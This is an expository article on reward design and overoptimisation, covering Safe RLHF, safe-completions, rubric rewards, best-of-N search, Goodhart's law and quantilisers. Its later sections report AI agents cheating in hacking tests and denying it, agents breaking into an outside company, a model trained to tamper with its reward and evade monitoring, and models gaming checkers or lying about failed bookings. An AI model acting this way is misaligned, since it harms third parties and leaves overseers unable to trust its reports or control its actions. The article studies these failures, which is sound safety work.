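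Comparisons alone are not enough for the cost model, because they give only differences in cost, and a limit requires a fixed point on the scale. The raters therefore also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Training uses these labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero, so that the predicted probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−cost)). A cost of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a cost of 2 means 88%.

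The chatbot then trains to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises and falls as it did for the brisk and gentle taxis. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but this is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning. Because the limit applies only to the average, many safe responses can make up for a few harmful ones, as with the taxis' near misses.

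Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.1% to 2.5% on the researchers' test questions, according to human raters, who also found the final model more helpful. Starting in the second round, testers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the improvement isn't due to the new method alone. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF's. The researchers tested no weight between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

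The limit also applies only to the harm that the cost model predicts. In the second and third rounds, the model misclassified the safety of roughly one response in seven. Later methods have addressed the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces this limit with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method balances reward and cost as the chatbot writes each answer, without changing the chatbot itself.

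### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI combined the two objectives differently for GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to either answer or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

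The newer training, called *safe-completions*, judges the answer instead of the request. A helpfulness score h and a safety score s each run from 0 to 1, and the reward for a response is

r = h × s

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting something safer. Here is how three answers to the firework question might score, using invented numbers.

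| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and how to find a licensed professional | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) rules out an answer only when s is zero. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.7. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful while strictly following the safety policy, but this formula lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation. It rules out serious violations only if the safety grader detects them and scores them zero.

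The researchers compared the two kinds of safety training by training two models that were otherwise alike. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
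| Matched pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, safe-completions also reduced by a third the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe. Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results, except for a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers attribute that drop to failures that were probably less severe.

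The largest gain in automated helpfulness scores, more than a point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests. This is partly due to the scale, on which a plain refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2. The scores also cover only safe answers, and the two models may have given safe answers to different prompts. The human comparison is better evidence because reviewers saw both models' answers to each prompt, though OpenAI ran that study too.

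### Writing the criteria down

A reward model's standards are hidden in the weights of a neural network. Developers can instead write their criteria in ordinary language and have a language model check each answer against them. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed *rule-based rewards*, which divide a safety policy into clauses and give feedback on each one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes them as a way to trade off helpfulness and safety. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses a fixed set of general principles for every task.

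A *rubric* is more specific, because each question has its own list of criteria and weights. Here is one for a question from a parent whose child has a fever.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 |
| Explains that the dose of medicine depends on the child's weight | 3 |
| Asks how old the child is | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −5 |

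*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives the usual formula. It adds the weights of the good things an answer contains to the absolute weights of the bad things it avoids, then divides by the maximum possible total, here 15. An answer that covers urgent care, asks the child's age and doesn't mention aspirin scores (5 + 2 + 5)/15 = 0.80. One that only suggests plenty of fluids scores 5/15 = 0.33. But an answer that meets all three good criteria and then recommends aspirin scores 10/15 = 0.67, twice as much as the harmless one. Because the score is a weighted sum, a large enough gain can outweigh any fault.

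Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their best version achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on a medical benchmark over training on a single overall grade from an AI judge. Rubrics also helped smaller judges grade better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes their use in mathematics, where bad reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that written criteria make the reward easier to interpret. A doctor could notice the problem with aspirin by reading the fever rubric, but nobody could notice it by looking at a reward model's weights.

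However, much of the difficulty then lies in applying the rubrics accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on medical and science questions, with either a weaker or a stronger AI model grading its answers. A panel of three leading AI models then checked the grades. Early in medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weaker grader newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

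The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only hinted at, or accepted an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required point. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several AI judges during training and includes their disagreement in the reward. This might catch a mistake that only one judge makes, but not one they all share.

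Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the stronger grader, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). Over 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

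The study trained only one model in each condition, and other AI models generated the rubrics. It also did not test whether adding more penalties would solve the problem.

Other written rules leave more of the weighing to judgement. The test in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, for example, is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". OpenAI trains its models to reason, before they answer, about such policies, including parts of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The general principles in Anthropic's constitution also need interpreting in each case.

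A grader that applies a written policy can handle cases that nobody listed, such as a taxi that has to cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down lorry. But two graders may read the same sentence differently. If a company replaces its grader with a newer model, it changes its evaluation function even if the policy's wording stays the same.

### Drafting a score from a description

Language models that can apply a written description of a goal may also be able to turn it into a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), using simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. They started with known reward functions, had one AI model describe each in words, and asked another to write a reward function from the description. They then measured how closely the original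 and new functions agreed in ranking 500 simulated runs, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

They also tested a less direct method. Two copies of the language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measures. A model then chooses between pairs of imagined outcomes that differ on at most two measures, and a program finds weights that fit the choices. The results below are for an insulin task in which avoiding health risks was the top priority.

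| What the model received | Model writes the reward | Model chooses between outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the goal | 0.16 | not tested |
| A realistic description | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| A very detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |

A result of 0.27 means the two functions agreed on about 64% of pairs, while 0.85 means about 93%. The model had enough information to make good choices but couldn't write a formula that made the same ones. This fits Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than producing. People had similar trouble in Rani and colleagues' experiment, where they were much better at recognising behaviour than specifying it.

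Choosing between outcomes gave better results in most of the other tasks, but worse ones in a traffic task with a realistic description. Each average comes from only three repetitions, and in some cases these varied widely. The researchers also didn't train any system on the new reward functions. A function can rank 93% of pairs correctly and still put a disastrous run at the top, just as the railway junction score was right about every setting except the one that led to a crash.

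### Has the problem become easier?

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump needed a complete list of what its user cared about. A language model can now flag the problem with a plan to rescue someone from a burning building by blowing the building up, without being told to. People disagree about whether this makes human values easier to encode.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that part of the problem of specifying human values had turned out to be easier than expected, in response to earlier writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes an AI that understands human values from a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. Such an AI might lie or say nothing about those values, whereas people could in principle connect the function to a search procedure. Barnett argues that MIRI's writers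 treated finding such a function as a major difficulty, partly because human values are complex, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one at the level of an ordinary person.

Barnett stresses at the start of his post that he doesn't claim MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand human values. Some critics still replied that the hard part was always getting a system to act on its understanding of those values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett accepts this distinction, but his claim is about whether people can get usable judgements out of the system. Another reply addresses that claim directly, arguing that a function about as accurate as an ordinary person may be good enough for everyday choices but not for a very powerful search, which would need a much more exact specification.

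Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Barnett on everyday judgements. The models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as those experts agree with each other. Without a rubric, the panel also detected that the trained model's answers had become longer and less accurate. A taxi company could similarly use a language model to read its planned routes and point out the children on the pavement, whom the company's list of objectives omits.

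But a model that understands a value may not score by it consistently. The o3 model had learned to reason about OpenAI's written policy and still gave opposite responses to two requests for the same information. Similarly, in the insulin results, a model that could choose well between outcomes wrote a reward function that ranked them poorly.

A model that can describe a value may still fail to act on it. Williams and colleagues took a model that had already been through safety training and trained it on user feedback. It learned to lie about failed bookings because the feedback rewarded this.

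The panel's success at spotting worse answers is also limited as evidence for Barnett's view, because the model in that experiment was trained to satisfy the rubrics and was not rewarded for pleasing judges who worked without them. If those judges' ratings had been the reward, the model might have learned to exploit their mistakes too.

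## What search does to errors in the score

Every evaluation function built from proxy measures or people's judgements makes errors. Search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it tends to keep candidates that the function overrates. A function can therefore be accurate on ordinary candidates and much less accurate on the ones that search selects.

### The best of a hundred

The simplest search is *best-of-N*, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so when N is 100 the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

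On average, half of the winner's score is error, because the score is the sum of true value and error, which have the same distribution. The winner has an expected true value of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77, although the average error among all 100 candidates is zero. If the errors were twice as large, with a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winner's score would be true value on average.

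The winner is still much better than a random candidate. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the general rule for normal distributions:

expected true value of the winner = ρ × (expected highest of N standard normal draws)

ρ is the correlation between score and true value, and true value is measured in standard deviations. In the example, ρ is 0.707, so the result is 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a perfect score. Searching more candidates can make up the difference. A search using this noisy score needs about 42 candidates to match a search using a perfect score with 10.

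Under these assumptions, the true value rises more slowly than it should but never falls. It can fall if the errors are instead concentrated in unusual candidates. Suppose a score is exact except for one kind of candidate, which appears once in 1,000 draws and scores 10 but has a true value of −3.

| Candidates | Winner's score (normal errors) | Winner's true value (normal errors) | Winner's true value (rare odd candidates) |
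|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

The score with the rare flaw looks better than the noisy score in most tests. Its correlation with true value is 0.92, against 0.71 for the noisy score, and it gives better results in searches of up to 100 candidates. A random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no candidate that triggers the flaw, but a search through 10,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it.

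Errors like this are plausible because designers and raters have ordinary cases in mind when they write rules and judge examples. A reward model's training data contains few strange answers, so its scores for them are less reliable.

Errors can also cancel the gains from search even when they are unrelated to quality. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large values are rare, but much less rare than in a normal one. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a wide enough search nearly always picks the candidate with the largest error, whose true value is only about average. Search does worse than average only if the function overrates candidates that are worse than average, like the odd ones in the table.

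### Earlier evidence

These effects are forms of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four variants. The *regressional* variant covers normal errors, and the *extremal* variant covers unusual candidates for which the usual relationship fails. In the *causal* variant, somebody changes a measure that doesn't bring about what they want, as when a taxi hangs back on an empty road to lengthen the gap in front. In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with other aims manipulates the measure.

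Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found a related problem in game search, showing that minimax can choose worse moves when it looks further ahead. In their models, the evaluation errors at neighbouring positions are independent, and they build up as minimax repeatedly takes the highest and lowest values. This *game-tree pathology* is mostly absent from chess, partly because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) trace the same bias in machine learning to 1993 work by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz, who found that a reinforcement learner will overrate its options if it takes the highest of several noisy estimates.

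In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgement, so that they could compute the "true" value of any answer, and trained others to imitate it. They then used best-of-N search, which picks the answer that an imitation scores highest out of N. As N grew, the true value of the chosen answer rose and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which stronger search or training raises the score while the true value stalls or falls.

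### A robot that chooses among 75 movements

A learned stand-in for human judgement has errors of its own. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* by starting with a scorer they could make accurate and adding errors to it. Their robot model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark with tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or simulated human hands.

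At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movement, with N between 1 and 75. A physics simulator predicts the next five control steps of each one, and the scorer computes

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × progress

Safety ranges from −1 to 0 and falls as the simulator predicts more violations, while progress ranges from −1 to 1. The arm carries out the highest-scoring sequence, then the process repeats, for up to 200 steps in total.

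The researchers tested three errors, each affecting only the scorer's simulator. The first adds random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The second makes the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third makes it respond too strongly. They ran every case ten times for each error and each N. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without any violation.

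| Pooled over all 60 cases | N = 1 | N = 75, flawed scorers | N = 75, accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Runs with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More search still helped on average, but the flawed scorers brought only about half the accurate one's improvement in safe completion and about a fifth of its reduction in violations. With noisy positions, the chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190, which fell to 0.020 when the accurate simulator rescored them. Noise can make an object appear to have moved towards its target, and the more predictions the program compares, the more likely it is to find one with a large error of this kind.

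A larger N did harm in some groups of tasks. The researchers chose the following examples after seeing the results, which means the examples illustrate what can happen but not how often.

| Tasks | Error in the scorer | Change in N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, highest difficulty | Arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, lowest difficulty | Arm too responsive | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% |
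| Avoiding obstacles, lowest difficulty | Noisy positions | 30 to 75 | 32% to 20% | 14% to 18% |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm too sluggish | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |

Each figure in the first three rows comes from 50 runs, and each figure in the last two comes from ten. The fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six runs. When Khattar and colleagues increased the number of runs per case from 10 to 18, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, while the accurate scorer stayed above 80%. The pattern for obstacles with an over-responsive arm weakened.

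Not all of these are clear cases of overoptimisation. When N rose from 30 to 75 with the over-responsive arm, the predicted scores of the chosen movements fell too. The example with obstacles and noisy positions fits the definition better, because the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217.

### Why a safety filter misses the worst cases

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can choose an unsafe movement. One is an *accepted* unsafe choice, in which the scorer predicts the violation but the progress score outweighs it. For example, a movement with a safety score of −0.2 and a progress score of 0.6 gets 0.4 in total, which beats a movement with no predicted violation and a progress score of 0.3. This can happen even when every prediction is right, and a designer can prevent it with a hard constraint.

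In a *missed* unsafe choice, the scorer predicts no violation but the accurate simulator finds one. To isolate these, the researchers applied a safety-first rule to saved decisions with noisy positions. The rule discards every movement with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining one with the most progress. It chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. Part of that increase may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count leaves out because none of the first five candidates looked safe. But missed choices also rose with more candidates when the simulated arm was too sluggish (from 17 to 50) or too responsive (from 16 to 42), and those counts leave out no decisions for this reason.

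The same scorer cannot filter these choices out. If the movement with the highest weighted score has no predicted violation, it also has the highest progress score of all the movements that look safe, so the safety-first rule would pick it too. Catching the violation requires information the scorer doesn't have, such as a reading from a touch sensor.

### Softer selection and new weights

The researchers tested two remedies at N = 75. *Soft best-of-N* draws a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to

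e^(βR/σ)

where R is the candidate's score, σ is the typical spread of scores and β sets how strongly the draw favours high ones. At β = 2, a candidate that scores one σ above another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to win. A candidate with an inflated score then no longer wins every time. The table shows a good value of β for each error.

| Error in the scorer | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
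|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too sluggish (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they use the β that did well on the same cases, and no single value was best for every error. With either arm error, soft selection completed more tasks safely than best-of-75 did with the accurate scorer (49.8%). That difference could be chance, but the accurate scorer also looks only five steps ahead, so its highest-scoring movement may not be the best for the whole task.

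The other remedy changes the weights on safety and progress to maximise the accurate score on saved decisions. With the over-responsive arm, it worked well for tasks near people, where safe completion rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75 instead of falling. Over all the held-out cases with that arm, however, the new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the sluggish arm, they lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%.

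For noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. The scorer's predictions of violations were so unreliable that ignoring them gave a better average score. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same cases. A company that tuned its weights this way could unintentionally remove safety from its score.

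### Searching through the steps of an answer

A language model can also search while it is still working on an answer. In *beam search* of width k, the program keeps k partial solutions, writes k possible next steps for each and keeps the best k of the k² results. Dalal and colleagues studied this with a simple model in which one candidate out of n is right, its true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and every score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from having the luckiest error. This equals Δ when

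n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, n is 2.6, and beam search of any width exceeds it. If Δ is 2σ, n is 8.4 and the widest beam within that limit is 2. If Δ is 3σ, n is 91 and the widest beam is 9. Halving a scorer's errors therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues then compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in subjects from mathematics to medicine. One was *perplexity*, which is lower, and counted as better, when the language model assigns its own text a higher probability. The other was a *process reward model*, which is trained to predict whether each step of an argument is correct. They widened the search with each scorer, using the same language models and questions.

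| Language model | Correct with perplexity, width 1 to 4 | Correct with process reward model, width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% to 71.4% | 71.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% to 54.3% | 59.2% to 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% to 38.5% | 42.3% to 51.2% |

The formula doesn't fully explain the falls in the perplexity column. If errors were unrelated to whether a step was right, choosing the highest score would always be at least as good as choosing at random, even with many more than n candidates. So if the falls are real, perplexity must systematically overrate some wrong steps, perhaps because they are fluent or familiar. But the falls may be noise, because the standard errors are large (3.4 points for Llama at width 4). Nobody tested widths above 4, so the width at which the process reward model stops helping is unknown.

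A mistake during beam search can be permanent, because the program may discard every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. If the chance of this is 5% at each step, the chance of avoiding it for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a bound of this form and compare step-by-step selection with best-of-N, which judges only finished answers. With the same process reward model, step-by-step selection did better than best-of-N in five of 16 combinations of language model, test and search budget, worse in nine and equally well in two.

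Because similar partial solutions tend to have similar errors, the remedy adds up the scores of the solutions it might keep and subtracts a penalty that is larger when they resemble one another. Suppose two nearly identical solutions score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated one scores 0.80. With a penalty strength of 0.3, the two similar solutions together score 1.78 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.18, while the best and the unrelated one score 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28. The search therefore keeps the unrelated solution, which it can still build on if the reward model has overrated the whole family of similar ones. This method had the best or equal best result in 14 of the 16 combinations, though some of the tests had only 30 problems.

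### Running a program instead of judging it

Computer code allows a direct comparison between an exact check and a learned one, because running a program shows whether its outputs are right. Reddy and Karmakar searched for very short programs that matched eight examples. When they selected programs by running the candidates, the average share of examples matched rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. With a simple learned scorer that used only the program's symbols, the share peaked near 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, hardly better than a random program.

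They registered their predictions, then repeated the test with about ten billion possible programs. This time the simple scorer's results levelled off instead of collapsing. A stronger learned scorer's results kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, from 0.06 to 0.36, but the improvement was a shrinking share of what running the programs would have achieved. The results were similar when two AI models judged real code without running it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's share of the possible gain fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on one set of problems, while the stronger judge's share hardly changed.

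Three of the ten predictions failed, and one had an invalid test. One failed prediction was that a scorer's correlation with true value would predict how much it gains from search outside the normal model. The simple scorer had a correlation of about 0.50 but achieved only 0.32 of the possible gain, while the weaker AI judge achieved 0.74 with a correlation of about 0.12. The gain depends on how well a scorer ranks the candidates near the top, which a correlation over all candidates barely measures.

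This suggests checking the candidates that search selects. In the experiment with short programs, retraining the scorer on the correct scores of 150 programs it had selected helped more than retraining it on 1,500 random programs. The advantage did not appear on real code, where the scorer was very weak and its selections contained too little information to learn from.

### Which errors training exploits

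Training also favours high scores, and it can push a model towards whatever kind of output the scorer overrates. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program was simple enough for a computer to work out exactly which features of each request had decided the outcome, so the researchers could train a model on a flawed checker while measuring the true quality of every explanation.

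One flawed checker tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. Adding features to an explanation can never make it fail this test, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The checker's average score reached 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact measure raised true quality to 0.87.

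A checker that scored only whether the model said "allow" or "block" soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors weakened the training signal, but the model could not exploit them. Errors that left the ranking of explanations nearly unchanged did no harm. The padding checker did damage every time the researchers repeated the training with other models and settings, though the amount varied.

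An incentive to cheat does not always lead to cheating. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an AI agent that designs systems for making predictions from data and gives reasons for its choices. A program checks each reason by undoing the choice and measuring how much accuracy drops, then averages the drops. If the agent gives eight reasons and only four matter, leaving out the other four doubles the average without improving the system.

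The number of reasons did not fall even when the researchers increased the weight of this average until its contribution to the score was up to 64 times the usual variation in accuracy. The agent could give fewer reasons, and did on four of six datasets when the researchers explained the scoring and told it to. Lee and colleagues don't take the lack of a fall as evidence that the measure is robust, because the agent made at most 38 proposals in a run and its feedback never mentioned the number of reasons. A longer search, or more informative feedback, might have led the agent to give fewer.

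When the agent could test features before giving its reasons, a larger share of its reasons passed the check on four datasets. On one of these, which covered credit applications, the share rose from 40% to 50%, while the average drop on data the agent had not seen shrank from 0.034 to 0.016. Special scoring rules for small designs may explain part of that change. But a company that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the explanations were getting better.

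### Agents that break rules outside the score

An AI agent with access to a computer can choose among far more actions than a robot arm can. If its score covers only whether it finishes the task, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes suggests that it will give up anything else for a small gain in that score. Designers usually state the other limits as instructions, but if the score doesn't include those instructions, it doesn't reward the agent for following them.

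AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for this in its tests of hacking ability. A model has to find a hidden "flag" while staying within a set scope, and AISI counts it as cheating to leave that scope or do anything the rules explicitly forbid. No model was told to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Most models did not admit it when asked afterwards. An AI monitor labelled the runs and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

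In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes this as an attempt to obtain the solution to a benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead concluded in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they were seeking something that could help them score well. The test measured success at hacking tasks but not harm to an outside company.

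These cases don't show how the models came to behave this way. Anthropic tested one possible cause in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments in which it knew cheating could earn reward. In later simulations, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Its misconduct seemed to serve only that task, but this was enough to make it take long series of harmful actions.

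Anthropic chose those environments because they were easy to cheat in, so the study gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on programming problems with a checker that had known weaknesses, and could not produce high rates of cheating in any run within their budget. The gap between the rewards given by the flawed checker and by a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward the models earned. Some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed checker missed, rather than from cheating.

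## Searching less hard, allowing for doubt, and asking

Few designers have an exact check like those in the coding experiments, so most have to use a score they know contains errors. They can limit the damage by searching less hard, lowering the score where it is least reliable, or making the system ask a person before it acts.

### Stopping early

In the earlier example with rare odd candidates, searching 1,000 candidates gave a much worse result than searching 100. A designer who knew this would stop at about 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach with chatbots, tuning the strength of the search to avoid overoptimisation. But the designer has to measure true value on at least a sample of cases to find the right stopping point, which varies between tasks.

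Developers limit training in a similar way, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the result falls further short of the ideal as the reward's errors grow and as this penalty shrinks.

Another option is to accept anything good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing* in the 1950s. A taxi could accept any route within five minutes of the fastest. But a threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable option the system picks, and the highest-scoring option always passes.

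*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximises one objective and requires the others to meet thresholds. In a preliminary test, a reward model scored chatbot answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless. The method can therefore require a score of at least −12 and maximise helpfulness. GPT-4 compared answers from this method, and from a leading method based on weighted sums, with a competitor's answers. It rated this method's answers at least as helpful as the competitor's more often, by a margin of 22.3%. But the 90% figure comes from ordinary answers. Up to one in ten answers that meet the threshold may be harmful, and a search for the most helpful answer could favour those.

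### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a more precise version of "good enough" in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantiliser* needs a *trusted distribution*, a source of actions that are usually safe, such as the ways human drivers handle a junction. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how common it is in the trusted distribution.

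If an action has probability p(a) in the trusted distribution, its probability rises to at most p(a)/q when the quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction. Let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never below zero. Then

expected harm = sum of (new probability × h(a)) ≤ sum of (p(a)/q × h(a)) = (1/q) × expected harm in the trusted distribution

If one human action in 10,000 is a disaster, the chance that a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a disaster is at most 100 × 1/10,000 = 1%. It reaches 1% only if every disaster scores in the top 1%. If the highest-scoring action is a disaster, a program that maximises the score will choose it every time.

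The table shows what a designer gives up for this protection when scores are normally distributed. Scores are in standard deviations above the average human action.

| q | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less to the score than the one before.

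Best-of-N has a similar limit on the chance of disaster if its candidates come from the trusted distribution, because N draws are at most N times as likely as one draw to include a disaster. With 100 candidates the limit is again 1%, but the winner's average score is 2.51, a little below the quantiliser's 2.67. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that quantilisers are optimal among methods that limit harm in this way.

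A quantiliser's safety and usefulness depend on its trusted distribution. If one human action in 100 were a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could select a disaster every time. By the earlier rule of 3/n, showing with 95% confidence that disasters are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 examples without one. In practice, the distribution would often be a program trained to imitate people, and it might make strange mistakes more often than people cause disasters. A quantiliser also can't select a good action that never occurs in the trusted distribution.

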